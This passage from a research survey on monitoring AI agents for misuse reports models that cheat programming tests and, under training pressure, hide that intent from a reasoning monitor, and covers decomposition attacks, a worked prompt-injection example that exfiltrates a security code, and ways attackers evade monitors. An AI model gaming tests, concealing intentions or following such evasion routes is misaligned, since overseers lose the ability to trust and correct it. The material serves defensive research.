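In a follow-up paper, *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) define the leak to an attacker as p₁ × log(p₁/p₀), where p₀ and p₁ are the attacker's confidence in the correct answer to a forbidden question before and after the attack. If confidence rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the leak is about 2.0 (using natural logarithms). If it rises from 0.001 to 0.009, also a ninefold increase, the leak is only about 0.02, because the attacker still doesn't know the answer. The measure counts all the model's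 answers together, so a leak can be large even if no single answer is harmful. They also prove that a defence which limits the leak makes the model less useful to honest users, who need some of the same information.

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) describes attacks in which only some of the steps are harmless. The attacker has a capable model that refuses harmful requests and a weak model that accepts them, and gives the difficult but harmless part of a task to the first and the easy but harmful part to the second. In one test, the goal was a working program with a deliberate security flaw. The attacker had Claude 3 Opus write the program without mentioning the flaw, then had Llama 2 70B add it. The combination succeeded in 43% of 300 cases, while neither model alone succeeded in more than about 3%.

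Those models are now old, the tasks were synthetic, and another language model judged the results, so the percentages matter less than the argument. The argument assumes a "bounded" attacker, one who can't produce the harmful output without help. Jones and colleagues think this assumption is realistic when the attacker wants to automate the work or when the task is beyond human ability.

This attack is harder for a monitor to detect than a mosaic prompt. With a mosaic prompt, one provider's records may contain every piece. In the test by Jones and colleagues, the capable model's provider would see only a request for an ordinary program, because the harmful part happened elsewhere.

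Better models could also make the harmless pieces more useful to an attacker. In *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) compare a real model with an ideal one that has learned its training data perfectly. They prove that the two models' chances of giving answers that combine into something forbidden differ by at most √(kΔ/2), where k is the number of questions and Δ measures how far the real model's answers to permitted questions are from the ideal model's. As Δ shrinks, the real model gets closer to giving whatever answers the data supports, harmful or not. The theorem doesn't prove that risk always rises with model size, though, and the bound is uninformative when kΔ exceeds 2, since two probabilities can't differ by more than 1.

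### How evidence accumulates over a sequence

A monitor that can read the whole sequence can combine weak evidence from each step. Suppose that one session in 10,000 is malicious, and that each step has a likelihood ratio of three, meaning it is three times as likely if the session is malicious as if it is harmless. *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the same ratio to measure how strongly an action supports the hypothesis that a player has departed from an expected strategy.

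Before the first step, the odds of malice are 1 to 9,999. If the steps are independent, each one multiplies the odds by three, so after n steps the odds are 3ⁿ to 9,999.

| Steps observed | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability of malice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.01% |
| 1 | 3 | 0.03% |
| 4 | 81 | 0.8% |
| 7 | 2,187 | 18% |
| 10 | 59,049 | 86% |

Each step is weak evidence on its own, and a filter that looked at each one separately would put the probability of an attack at 0.03% all ten times. An attacker can slow the accumulation of evidence by adding requests that are more typical of honest users. A request that is three times as likely in a harmless session as in an attack cancels one suspicious step.

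Statisticians have used this kind of calculation since the 1940s. In the sequential probability ratio test, as *Deception in Linear-Quadratic Control* (2026) defines it, an observer computes the ratio after every observation. The observer rejects the innocent hypothesis if the ratio reaches an upper limit, accepts it if the ratio falls to a lower limit, and otherwise keeps watching. According to *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026), Abraham Wald proved that this test needs the fewest observations on average for a given power if the observations are independent and follow the same distribution.

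The steps of an agent's run are rarely independent. Suppose seven of the ten steps come from one scanning program that always performs the same seven operations. After the first operation, the other six follow whether or not the user is an attacker, so they add no evidence. The ten steps then provide only as much evidence as four independent steps, and the probability of malice is 0.8%. A monitor that multiplied all ten ratios would wrongly put it at 86%.

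Dependence can also make the naive calculation miss an attack. In the phishing example, writing an IT notice and opening an e-mail account are each about as common among honest users as among attackers, so their separate ratios are close to one. But an IT department has little reason to send its notice from a newly created outside account. The evidence is in the combination, because a decomposition attack splits a harmful task into steps that look harmless separately.

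A detector can avoid both errors by estimating how likely each step is *given everything that came before*, first if the session is malicious and then if it is harmless. Dividing the first probability by the second gives a ratio for each step, and the product of these ratios equals the ratio for the whole sequence, whether or not the steps are independent. This method also limits false alarms. By Ville's inequality, the chance that a harmless session ever reaches a combined ratio of N is at most 1 in N, however long it runs. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) proves a similar guarantee without requiring independence, provided that the chance of a suspicious event in normal operation stays below a known limit, whatever has happened before.

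Nobody knows these conditional probabilities exactly. Those for the malicious case are especially hard to estimate, because attackers change their methods and records of real attacks are scarce. *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems* suggests averaging the ratio over a range of plausible deviations, which helps if the real attack resembles one of them. A language model used as a monitor makes a rough, implicit version of the same judgement, and its suspicion score isn't necessarily a calibrated probability.

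### When the innocent explanation is an authorised test

The worked example compares an attacker with an ordinary user, who rarely scans networks or tries exploits, but authorised testers routinely do both.

Suppose now that 10,000 sessions include one attack, ten authorised tests and 9,989 ordinary sessions. As before, each suspicious step is three times as likely in an attack as in an ordinary session, but it is also three times as likely in a test. After ten such steps, the probability of ordinary use has fallen to 1.5%, while the probability of an authorised test is 89.5% and that of an attack is only 9%. More scans and exploits would hardly change this. Because they are equally likely in tests and attacks, a test remains ten times as probable as an attack, and the probability of an attack can never exceed 1 in 11.

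Collecting more of the same evidence therefore doesn't help. *E-valuator* (2025), which uses sequential tests to predict whether an agent's run will succeed, states the general rule that if scores have the same distribution under both hypotheses, no test based on them can do better than random guessing.

To separate the two explanations, a monitor needs actions that a tester would have less reason to take:

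- **Targets outside the scope.** A client can only authorise tests of systems it controls or has permission to test. A connection to another organisation's server is strong evidence if the monitor has a reliable list of permitted targets. Even then, an honest tester can mistype an address or follow a link to a supplier's system.
- **Bulk copying of data.** Copying a whole database adds risk for the client but proves little more than a few records would.
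- **Lasting hidden access.** A tester who creates a hidden account by agreement would be expected to document and remove it. An account that is missing from the final report is more suspicious, but the monitor can't know this until the run is over.
- **Deletion of logs.** Testers need records of their work, as Claude pointed out in the Mexican case, so they have little reason to delete logs unless the client agreed to it.

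None of these actions proves malice, but a single one can greatly raise the odds of an attack. Suppose the odds that the activity is an attack rather than a test start at 1 to 10. An action that is 20 times as likely in an attack as in a test raises them to 2 to 1, or a probability of about 67%. A second such action shouldn't automatically multiply the odds by 20 again, because the two actions may be related. For example, an intruder who creates a hidden account will probably also want to delete the logs, so those actions are not independent.

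Most of this evidence also appears late, because copying, hidden access and log deletion usually follow a successful break-in. A monitor that relies on these signs may raise the alarm only after the damage has begun, but an out-of-scope target can be visible from the first connection.

### Whether actions can reveal intent

A sceptic could object that actions can never reveal intent, since even a full trace may fit both an attack and a test. In a mathematical version of this objection, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues use Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation, to show that no algorithm can decide for every possible program whether its behaviour is permissible. They acknowledge that the theorem applies to idealised machines with unlimited memory, although checking what real programs do is also hard.

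A monitor can be useful without proving intent, which the objection rightly says it can't do. It only needs to show that an attack is probable enough to justify a closer look. Suppose a review costs $50 and catching an attack in time saves $5,000. A review is then worthwhile whenever the probability of an attack is above 1%. In the first worked example, five steps are enough because they raise the probability to 2.4%. By Ville's inequality, a monitor that flags sessions when the combined ratio reaches 243, as it does after those five steps, will flag at most about 41 of 10,000 harmless sessions.

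Pramod and colleagues use a version of this approach that doesn't require knowing how common attacks are. The operator decides how many harmless runs its reviewers have time to check, sets the threshold from the scores of harmless traces, and tries to catch as many attacks as possible within that limit. They note that earlier work on AI control, which studies how to use models that might be working against their operators, allowed human review of only 2% of runs.

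A probability of 2.4% may justify a review, but it would be a poor reason to ban a customer. The sceptic is still right when an attacker does only what an authorised tester would do, because the trace would look the same for both.

A human reviewer who reads the same trace has the same problem. The review is much more useful if it adds new information, such as the client's confirmation that it ordered the test. Sun and colleagues list "scoped authorization" (permission limited to particular operations) among the independent signals that could help a service when its record of requests can't.

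### When the monitor sees only part of the sequence

All these calculations assume that the monitor has access to the relevant steps. Suppose the attacker in the first example spreads ten steps over five accounts that nobody can connect. Each account shows two steps, and the probability of malice for each account is 0.09%. A monitor that kept every account's full history would still calculate 0.09%, because the other eight steps aren't in that account's history.

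Even a monitor that sees every account may be unable to link requests that belong together. Sun and colleagues prove this by comparing two cases in which a service receives requests for pieces A, B and C from three accounts it can't link. In the first, one attacker owns all three accounts and combines the answers on a private machine. In the second, the accounts belong to three strangers who never share anything. The service's records are identical in both cases, so any monitor that relies only on those records will respond the same way. More memory or computing power can't change this, and neither can a better summary or risk score calculated from the same records.

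The monitor can still block requests, but this means refusing some honest users too. Sun and colleagues calculate the best possible result for a defender who knows exactly what each request provides but can't tell whose answers will end up together. In one version of their example, 91 harmful tasks need 365 pieces in total, and honest users also request each piece once. The defender can stop a task by blocking one of its pieces, but has to treat the attacker's request and the honest one alike. Stopping all 91 tasks therefore means refusing 91 of the 365 honest requests, or 25%. If the defender may refuse only 1% of honest requests, at least 96% of the attacks succeed.

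This result assumes that honest and malicious requests come from equally unfamiliar accounts. If honest users return with established accounts while the attacker has to keep opening new ones, a new account is itself evidence of an attack, and the defender can stop attacks while giving up much less. The proof also doesn't rule out using information from outside the requests, such as verified identities or trustworthy records of what somebody did with the answers.

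Pramod and colleagues point out that when one agent divides a task among several others, its trace contains every request it sends, which makes it the natural trace to monitor. This works only if the operator controls that agent. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* makes a similar point about a monitor that reads every agent's context. Such a monitor would turn the problem back into judging a single sequence, but in practice the agents may belong to different parties.

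Even when one provider holds all the sessions, it still has to find the ones that belong together. Liao and colleagues give the harmless analogy of someone building a robot who asks about battery chemistry, motor torque and sensor calibration in separate conversations. The questions have few words in common, so a search for similar text could easily miss the connection. A monitor can't judge the combined purpose until those conversations are grouped.

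## Measuring how far an agent's actions match its plan

To judge a sequence of actions, a monitor has to decide how suspicious each one is. A declared plan can help, because an action that the plan accounts for needs less explanation than one it doesn't. The monitor has to match the agent's actions to the planned steps and then decide how to interpret any that don't match.

### Conformance checking

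Companies had this problem long before AI agents existed. A company often has an official procedure for handling an order, and its software logs what employees did with each order. In *Conformance Checking of Processes Based on Monitoring Real Behavior*, Rozinat and van der Aalst asked whether the log agrees with the procedure (the "model"), a comparison researchers call conformance checking.

*A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking* (Rehse, Grohs and colleagues, 2025) describes three main techniques. The simplest derives rules from the model, such as that one activity must always follow another, and counts the rules that a run broke. Another replays the log on the model one event at a time and notes where a required step is missing. *Replaying History on Process Models for Conformance Checking and Performance Analysis* (van der Aalst, Adriansyah and van Dongen) also uses replay to study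 bottlenecks.

The third technique, alignment, is the current state of the art. A program looks for the permitted sequence of steps that is closest to the log and pairs the two. An action in the log without a partner counts as inserted, and a required step without a partner counts as missing. Each departure has a cost, and the run gets a fitness score:

fitness = 1 − (cost of the best alignment ÷ cost of the worst case)

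In the worst case nothing matches, so every action counts as inserted and every planned step as missing. A fitness of 1 means the run matches the model completely.

Suppose an agent declares a two-step plan to scan host A (a computer on a network) and write a report. The table aligns this plan with two invented runs.

| Plan | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Scan A | Scan A | Scan A |
| – | Scan B | Retry the scan of A |
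| – | Log in with a found password | Retry the scan of A |
| – | Copy a table from a database | Look at the scanner's manual |
| Report | Report | Report |

Each run has three inserted actions and no missing steps, so if every departure from the plan has a penalty of 1, the total penalty is 3. The worst case, with five inserted actions and two missing steps, has a penalty of 7. Both runs therefore have a fitness of 1 − 3/7 = 0.57, although the agent broke into something and took data in the first run and only had trouble with a scanner in the second.

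### Consequences, length and vague plans

One remedy is to give some departures from the plan more weight than others. Suppose the operator assigns a weight of 0 to retrying a step or checking the manual, 1 to scanning an unplanned host, and 10 each to using a found password and copying data. The departures in the first run then total 21, and those in the second total 0.

Someone has to set these weights by judging which actions are dangerous, since the plan contains no information about that. The plan only determines which actions are excused, so if it had included "log in to B and copy the table as proof of access", neither action would have counted against the agent. That would be the right result only if a client had really ordered the test. A user with a false purpose can therefore do well on this measure by having the agent list the harmful steps in its plan.

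Dividing by the worst case also hides serious departures in long runs. If the plan had 50 steps and the agent carried out all of them plus the same three unplanned actions, the worst case would be 103 and the unweighted fitness 1 − 3/103 = 0.97. The break-in would be just as serious but would barely lower the score. A misuse monitor should probably use the total weighted cost, or the largest cost of any single departure, without dividing by the worst case.

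Vague plans are a bigger problem. If the agent had declared only that it would "assess the network", both runs would match the plan perfectly. Process mining has a separate measure for this. *Evaluating Conformance Measures in Process Mining using Conformance Propositions* (2019) distinguishes fitness from precision, which concerns how much behaviour a model allows that nobody observed. "Assess the network" allows almost anything, so its precision is very low. An operator could reject such plans and require the agent to name its hosts and operations before it starts. This would make it easier to notice when an agent drifts from its task, but it would also annoy honest users, who are often vague because they don't yet know what the work will involve.

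According to Rehse and colleagues, few companies use conformance checking in practice, partly because they may not have a process model to compare the log with. An agent can easily write a new plan for every run, which can serve as that model, but its logs are harder to use. They contain commands instead of the activity names that a company's software records, so somebody has to decide which planned step each command belongs to.

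*AgentLTL* (2026) adapts conformance checking to agents by treating each tool call as a typed event tied to the specific things it acts on. In the example, a monitor that recorded only "scan" would treat the scan of host B as a repeat of the planned step. *ContractEval* (Singh, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) sorts departures from the plan into kinds, including skipped steps, wrong order and extra actions. The researchers planted such failures in test cases. Language models that judged the output or the trace missed many of them, whereas the researchers' method found all of them when it had correct lists of the expected and observed steps. When a language model had to extract those lists from text, the results got worse and depended on how the researchers calibrated the system. Comparing the steps is therefore fairly easy, and most of the difficulty lies in turning text and commands into comparable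 steps.

### Forerunners in computer security

In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996) recorded the system calls that ordinary programs made during normal use and stored short sequences of them as a profile of expected behaviour. Several known intrusions through a mail program and a printing program produced sequences missing from the profile. This method needs no declared plan because it uses past behaviour instead, but it can mistake a rare but legitimate action for an attack.

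*Intrusion Detection via Static Analysis* (Wagner and Dean, 2001) eliminated false alarms by deriving the model of a program's expected behavior from its source code. The code determines which system calls the program can make and in what order, so a program that runs its own unaltered code never departs from the model. However, the more precise versions of the model slowed some programs too much to be practical, and attackers could still evade detection by keeping to calls that the program could have made anyway.

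An agent has no source code of this kind. Its model can produce almost any command at any step, and its plan doesn't limit what it can do, so a departure from the plan may be innocent. Wagner and Dean's guarantee against false alarms therefore doesn't apply to agents.

*Checking App Behavior Against App Descriptions* (Gorla, Tavecchia and colleagues, 2014) is the closest forerunner of checking a stated purpose against actions. It presents CHABADA, a system that grouped more than 22,500 Android apps by the topics in their store descriptions, then looked within each group for apps that used sensitive functions in unusual ways. For example, a weather app that sends text messages stands out among weather apps, though the same behaviour would be normal in a messaging app. Without having seen examples of malware, CHABADA flagged 56% of malicious apps and about 16% of harmless ones. A flag was thus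 about 3.5 times as likely for a malicious app as for a harmless one, which makes it useful evidence but a poor reason to remove an app from a store.

CHABADA compared each app with others that made similar claims, so it didn't need to work out from a description exactly what an app was allowed to do. The same approach could help with vague plans. A monitor could compare a run described as "assess the network" with other runs described that way, and detect that few of them copy database tables. It would need a large collection of honest runs for each purpose, and attackers could contaminate that collection with their own runs. Authorised security tests would also be hard to judge this way, because honest testers use many of the same techniques as attackers.

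### Adherence to declared plans in experiments

Several research groups have measured how closely agents follow plans on harmless tasks. They mostly wanted to make agents more reliable, so their results include no cases of misuse. But the results can be used to estimate how often agents depart from their plans during legitimate use, an estimate that a misuse monitor needs.

Oota and colleagues found that agents carried out their own plans in order in only 12% to 68% of runs. They tested three language models on two sets of web tasks, a set of software repairs, and a set of household tasks in a simulated home. A program removed any planned steps it couldn't check and matched the rest to the agent's actions by fixed rules. A run passed only if every remaining step had a matching action and the matches came in the planned order.

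Agents followed longer plans much less often. On the household tasks, they kept to plans of four or five steps in about 37% to 50% of runs, depending on the model. The range fell to about 5% to 21% for plans of six or seven steps, and to nearly zero for longer plans. Misuse often involves long tasks, as does much legitimate work, so a monitor would tend to be least reliable on the long runs where an operator most needs it.

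The program allowed any number of extra actions between planned steps. In one example, an agent planned to go to a countertop, take a mug, clean it in the sink and put it in the coffee machine. It went to one countertop and then to a second, where it took a mug. The rule is sensible for a study of whether agents do what they planned, because the unplanned second trip shouldn't make the run count as a failure.

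A misuse monitor couldn't use the same rule. In the invented first run, the agent scanned host A and wrote its report in the planned order, so it would pass. The scan of host B, the login and the copied table all came between planned steps, where the rule ignores them. But an honest agent that accidentally skipped its report would fail. The harm in misuse usually comes from actions the agent added to its plan, so a monitor needs to give more weight to inserted actions than to missing ones.

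Even people found it hard to decide whether an agent had followed its plan. Two annotators independently judged 100 of the household runs and agreed on 71. Their Cohen's kappa was only 0.35, where 0 means they agreed no more often than chance and 1 means they always agreed. The program's agreement with each annotator was about as low, with kappas of 0.31 and 0.34. The percentages above are therefore rough, and sending disputed cases to a human reviewer wouldn't necessarily settle them.

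Oota and colleagues also tried enforcing the plan, with programs that controlled which step the agent worked on next. On the household tasks, one model's success rate rose from 48% with the generic loop to 92% with the best of these programs, although that program could try up to four plans and keep the most promising result. Enforcement didn't guarantee a finished plan. When the program followed a fixed plan without revising it, agents completed every step within the permitted number of actions in only 54% to 73% of household tasks. (Monitors that enforce the user's task, rather than the agent's own plan, are a separate approach with its own experiments.)

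### Measures that count unplanned actions

Liu and colleagues used a measure that does penalise unplanned work. They gave coding agents a four-phase plan: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a new test, fix it, and check the fix. They recorded 21,120 runs with four models and eight versions of the instructions, one of which left out the plan entirely. For each run they calculated the share of planned phases that the agent carried out, the share in the correct relative order, and a score called plan phase fidelity:

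plan phase fidelity = number of planned phases ÷ number of different phases that were planned or observed

If an agent carries out all four planned phases and one phase that was not in the plan, its fidelity is 4/5, or 0.80. Repeating a phase does not lower the score, because each distinct phase counts only once.

The most common unplanned work that Liu and colleagues describe was running the project's existing tests, which the standard plan didn't mention. GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small often did this, and it lowered their fidelity even though it is a good way to check a repair. When Liu and colleagues added these test runs to the plan, all four models had a perfect fidelity of 1.00. Much of the earlier mismatch for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small had therefore come from an incomplete plan.

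GPT-5 mini, one of the models that adapted the plan to the difficulty of the problem, followed it more closely on hard problems than on easy ones. But overall compliance fell by an average of 13% on a harder benchmark. An operator who sets an alert threshold using one kind of task could get many more false alarms on another. Reminding the agent of the plan every five steps reduced some of the departures, so it would be a simple way to reduce false alarms too.

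The labels in this study were much more reliable than those for the household tasks. Two researchers and the automatic labelling agreed almost perfectly on a sample of 320 actions (a kappa of 0.99, using the version for more than two raters). However, the phases were broad, which made agreement easier but removed the details that distinguish misuse from ordinary work. For example, any inspection of files or directories counted as finding the relevant code, so an agent that opened a user's private login keys would probably have appeared to be following the plan.

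In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) analysed 5,851 coding sessions that developers had recorded in their own projects, rather than benchmark runs. A language model extracted the plans from what the agents wrote. In the 2,646 sessions with both a recoverable plan and a log of actions, agents abandoned an average of 27.7% of their planned steps.

They defined divergence as

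divergence = 1 − (length of the longest matching sequence ÷ number of planned steps)

where the matching sequence contains planned steps that also appear in the log in the same order. The average was 0.357. Like the rule in the household study, this measure ignores extra actions, because only planned steps appear in the denominator. The next table applies the different measures to the two invented runs.

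| Measure | First run, with the break-in | Second run, with the retries |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment fitness, all departures equal | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Rule of Oota and colleagues | Pass | Pass |
| Divergence of Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich | 0 (none) | 0 (none) |
| Plan phase fidelity of Liu and colleagues, if each different action is a phase | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| Total cost with the invented weights | 21 | 0 |

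Plan phase fidelity ranks the runs correctly, but only because retries don't count as new phases. If the second agent had looked at a manual, checked its network connection and updated the scanner, its fidelity would also have been 0.40. Only the weighted cost reflects what the actions did.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also found that divergence did not predict whether a developer would later change or remove the agent's code. The odds ratio was 1.00, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.74 to 1.35, so a large effect is unlikely. This is good evidence that agents often depart from their plans during ordinary work without making the result worse. It doesn't show that such departures are useless as a sign of an attack, because correcting code is very different from discovering misuse.

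The study also found that an agent's plan can be unclear. Some agents kept a structured task list and also described their next steps in prose. In the 535 sessions with both, the two versions had an average agreement score of 0.275 on a scale from 0 to 1. Agents tended to write the list early and cover the whole request, whereas the prose tended to come after they had read the code and cover the next few steps. The study used a language model to extract plans from the prose, and in a hand-checked sample, 33 of the 171 steps it produced were not in the agent's text. A monitor that relied on this model would sometimes flag an agent for skipping a step that the agent had never planned.

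### Language models as judges of plan adherence

A language model can also judge the match directly, without formulas or fixed labels. *What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a set of language-model judges for its Goal-Plan-Action framework. One judge assesses whether the agent's actions followed its plan. Others assess things such as the quality of the plan, tool use and the consistency of the reasoning.

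The researchers tested the plan-adherence judge on recorded runs of a research agent that searched the web and inspected files. One person scored each run from 0 to 3, and a second person checked the scores. On the 59 test runs, the judge's scores matched the human scores 86.4% of the time after the researchers merged the two middle scores. Their correlation on the original scale was 0.917, where 1 would be perfect. The judge's scores were also fairly consistent when it scored the same runs five times.

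The judge was less accurate at identifying individual errors. Annotators had attributed 65 errors in the test runs to a failure to follow the plan. The judge caught about 58 of them, a recall of 0.89, but its precision, meaning the share of its flags that were correct, was only 0.52. (Precision in process mining is a different measure.) Jia and colleagues point out that the annotations were incomplete and that some of the flags counted as false alarms were real errors, so the true precision is probably higher. They had also designed the judges to miss as few errors as possible.

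These results are more encouraging for debugging agents than for finding rare attacks, because precision depends on how common the errors are. The test runs contained 281 annotated errors in 59 traces, or nearly five per trace, while misuse might affect one run in several thousand. The judge also compared actions with the latest version of the plan, including any replanning. That is fair to an agent that has learned something new, but if an agent rewrote its plan just before logging in to host B, the judge would count the login as adherence. A misuse monitor should keep the original plan and treat each revision as an event that needs explaining.

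The judge also needs a plan to read. Jia and colleagues couldn't use it on their other two collections of runs, from a coding agent and a data-analysis agent, because neither agent's trace contained an explicit plan. Fewer than half of the real coding sessions with a log had a recoverable plan. An operator could require every agent to write a plan, but an attacker who controls the program around the agent could leave out this requirement.

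### Stated reasoning as a declaration

Many agents write some reasoning before each action, which gives a monitor a new declaration at every step. This reasoning will usually match the action that follows. For example, an agent about to log in to host B may well write that it will do so to see where else the password works. It is therefore more useful to compare the reasoning with the stated purpose, the scope or the original plan, and to look for intentions that don't belong there.

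The OpenAI paper *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) studied a reasoning model that learned to cheat on programming tasks by making the tests pass without solving the problem. A second language model monitored its runs. The monitor caught about 60% of the cheating when it saw only the agent's actions and outputs. It caught about 95% when it also saw the agent's reasoning, because the agent often wrote that it intended to get around the tests.

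The researchers then used the monitor in training, penalising the agent when its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. With enough of this training, the agent still cheated but no longer revealed this intention in its reasoning, so the monitor lost much of its value. The researchers recommended that developers avoid putting strong pressure of this kind on a model's reasoning, even if some undesirable reasoning remains.

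In that experiment, the agent knew it was misbehaving. An agent that believes a user's false purpose has no such intention to reveal, so the gain from 60% to 95% may not carry over to misuse by a lying user. The agent's reasoning could still help if the agent notices that something is wrong, as Claude did in the Mexican government case. A monitor could look for such doubts and treat them as evidence, even if the user later talked the agent out of them.

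Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) found in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* that models often don't mention what influenced their answers. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint about the answer, and looked at cases where the hint had changed the model's choice. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in about 39%. The researchers also trained models in settings where a flaw let them earn rewards for wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw in almost every case, but in most of the settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

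These findings seem to contradict those of Baker and colleagues, but the tasks were very different. A model can follow a hint without much reasoning, whereas cheating on a programming task may take several steps of planning. This fits the earlier finding that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. A complicated intrusion probably requires a lot of reasoning, which is a reason for some optimism, but a single harmful action, such as sending a file to the wrong address, may require hardly any.

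OpenAI's monitoring tests of GPT-6 Astra suggest that newer models may also reveal less. Recall measured on one model may therefore not hold for the next, so an operator who upgrades the agent would have to test the monitor again.

The effect is largest when a monitor treats clean reasoning as a sign of innocence. If suspicious reasoning appeared in 95% of harmful runs and 5% of harmless ones, clean reasoning would divide the odds of harm by 19, which would justify paying much less attention to the run. If it appeared in only 25% of harmful runs and still 5% of harmless ones, clean reasoning would reduce the odds by about a fifth. Suspicious reasoning would still be worth investigating, since it would be five times as likely in a harmful run as in a harmless one.

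Many monitors have little reasoning to work with. Only 11.5% of the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied contained a separate record of the agent's thinking, and the typical entry was 40 characters long, which suggests the software had stored summaries. A company that runs agents on another provider's model may therefore have to rely mainly on actions, even if a provider with full access might not.

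### Innocent mismatch and false alarms

The plan-following experiments can be used to roughly estimate how many false alarms a simple monitor would raise. Suppose that 20 of 100,000 runs are misuse and that the monitor flags every run in which the agent failed to carry out its plan in order. In the tests by Oota and colleagues, this monitor would have flagged between 32% and 88% of harmless runs. Even at 32%, it would flag about 32,000 harmless runs. If it also caught all 20 cases of misuse, which is unlikely, reviewers would find one real case in about 1,600 flags.

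The same figures limit how much evidence a mismatch can provide. A flag that appears in 32% of harmless runs can be at most about three times as likely in a harmful run, because no probability exceeds 100%. At 88%, it can be at most 1.14 times as likely, which is almost no evidence. A deceived agent may also carry out a harmful plan exactly as written, so mismatches could be less common in misuse than in honest work.

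Flagging every unplanned action would be worse. The sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich analysed had a median of 59 actions, and those with a plan had a median of six planned steps. If each planned step matched one action, 53 actions would be left over and the unweighted fitness would be 1 − 53/65 = 0.18, far below that of the invented break-in. One planned step can cover many actions, such as reading ten files to find a bug. A monitor that allowed for this would give fairer scores, but it would have to determine which actions a broad step covers, and counting more actions as covered would also help an attacker.

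Weighting by consequence should reduce false alarms considerably. In the same collection of sessions, only 1,148 of 355,942 actions, or 0.3%, matched a pattern for irreversible commands such as deleting whole folders or overwriting a project's shared history. Because each session contains many actions, these commands could still have appeared in up to about 21% of the sessions with a log, if each came from a different session. The share would be lower if some sessions contained several, and fewer sessions would be flagged if the monitor did not flag commands that the agent had announced in its plan.

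Operators need that last figure, the share of harmless runs with a serious action that the agent didn't announce, but none of these experiments measured it. If it were 1%, and half of all misuse included such an action, the monitor would flag 10 of the 20 harmful runs and about 1,000 harmless ones, or one real case in roughly 101 flags. A team of reviewers could handle that many flags. The share would almost certainly be higher for agents that do security testing, because logging in with a found password is often part of the job, and few testers can announce in advance which passwords they will find.

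## Experiments with monitors that check each action against the task

Agents often depart from their own plans for good reasons, so several research groups have built monitors that check each action against the user's request instead. These monitors don't flag an unplanned action as long as it helps with the task. In tests they stop most prompt injections, but they rely on the user being honest.

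### How a task check works

In *The Task Shield*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2024) describe an early monitor of this kind. A language model first extracts the user's instructions and lists them as tasks. It then extracts the instructions in everything that follows, including the agent's messages, its proposed tool calls and the text that tools return. The monitor scores each instruction from 0 to 1 on how much it contributes to each of the user's tasks, and adds up the scores. If a tool call's total is 0, the monitor blocks the call and sends the agent a warning with a reminder of the user's tasks. The agent can try again.

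Actions also get credit for helping indirectly. If the user wants to book a meeting room, checking which rooms are free gets a high score even though it doesn't book one. If the user wants to share a budget with colleagues, searching the recent files for the budget gets a medium score because it is a reasonable attempt.

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise today's e-mails and send the summary to Alice. One of the e-mails contains a hidden instruction to send the user's Facebook security code to an attacker.

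1. The monitor stores two tasks: summarise the e-mails, and send the summary to Alice.
2. The agent proposes to read the inbox. The summary requires this, so the monitor allows it.
3. The inbox comes back with the hidden instruction. The monitor extracts it, finds that it serves neither task and adds a warning to the text.
4. The agent follows the hidden instruction anyway and searches the inbox for the code. The monitor may allow this, because searching the inbox looks like part of the summary.
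5. The agent proposes to send the code to the attacker. This serves neither task, so the monitor blocks it and repeats the user's tasks.
6. The agent writes the summary and sends it to Alice.

A subtler injection would change only the address, so that the summary went to the attacker. Sending an e-mail is part of the task, so the monitor has to check the recipient as well as the tool. Detection is harder still if the user asks the agent to complete a to-do list, because the agent is then supposed to follow instructions in a document, and an injected item may look like any other.

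Some designs can also send a doubtful action to a reviewer. *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* (2026) describes a server that compares what the agent declares about a tool call with the call itself. The server denies the call if the tool, target or effect doesn't match. It sends the call for review if the agent has understated the risk or given no basis for the call in the operator's policy.

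### AgentDojo and AgentDyn

Most of these experiments use *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a set of simulated applications. Its four environments are an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. It includes 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill, and 27 attacker goals, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker. Pairing each user task with each attacker goal in the same environment gives 629 test cases.

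The attack success rate is the share of cases in which the agent achieves the attacker's goal. Utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes, with or without an attack. A program calculates both by checking the agent's output and the state of the applications, for example whether a payment went through. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge.

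In these experiments, more capable models also tended to be easier to attack, because weaker models often failed to carry out the attacker's instructions even when they tried. A low attack success rate can therefore mean only that the agent isn't very capable.

A newer benchmark, AgentDyn, has 60 user tasks and 560 injection cases, with longer runs. Some of the instructions the agent finds in outside content are legitimate, so a monitor can't do well by ignoring them all.

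### Results against prompt injection

*LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis et al., 2025) describes AlignmentCheck, a monitor in Meta's free security software for agents. After each action, a language model reads the user's goal, the agent's earlier steps and the latest action, and judges whether the agent is pursuing a different goal. The model doesn't read tool outputs directly, so it is harder for a prompt injection in those outputs to fool both the agent and the monitor.

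*ActGuard* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compares each action with the agent's own prediction, made at every step, of one to three tools it may use next. If the agent then chooses a different tool, the monitor hides passages from earlier tool outputs one at a time to measure how much each one pushed the agent towards that tool. It also searches for the source of addresses and commands in the call. A second language model reads the suspicious passages alongside the user's request and removes those it classifies as injections, and the agent chooses again.

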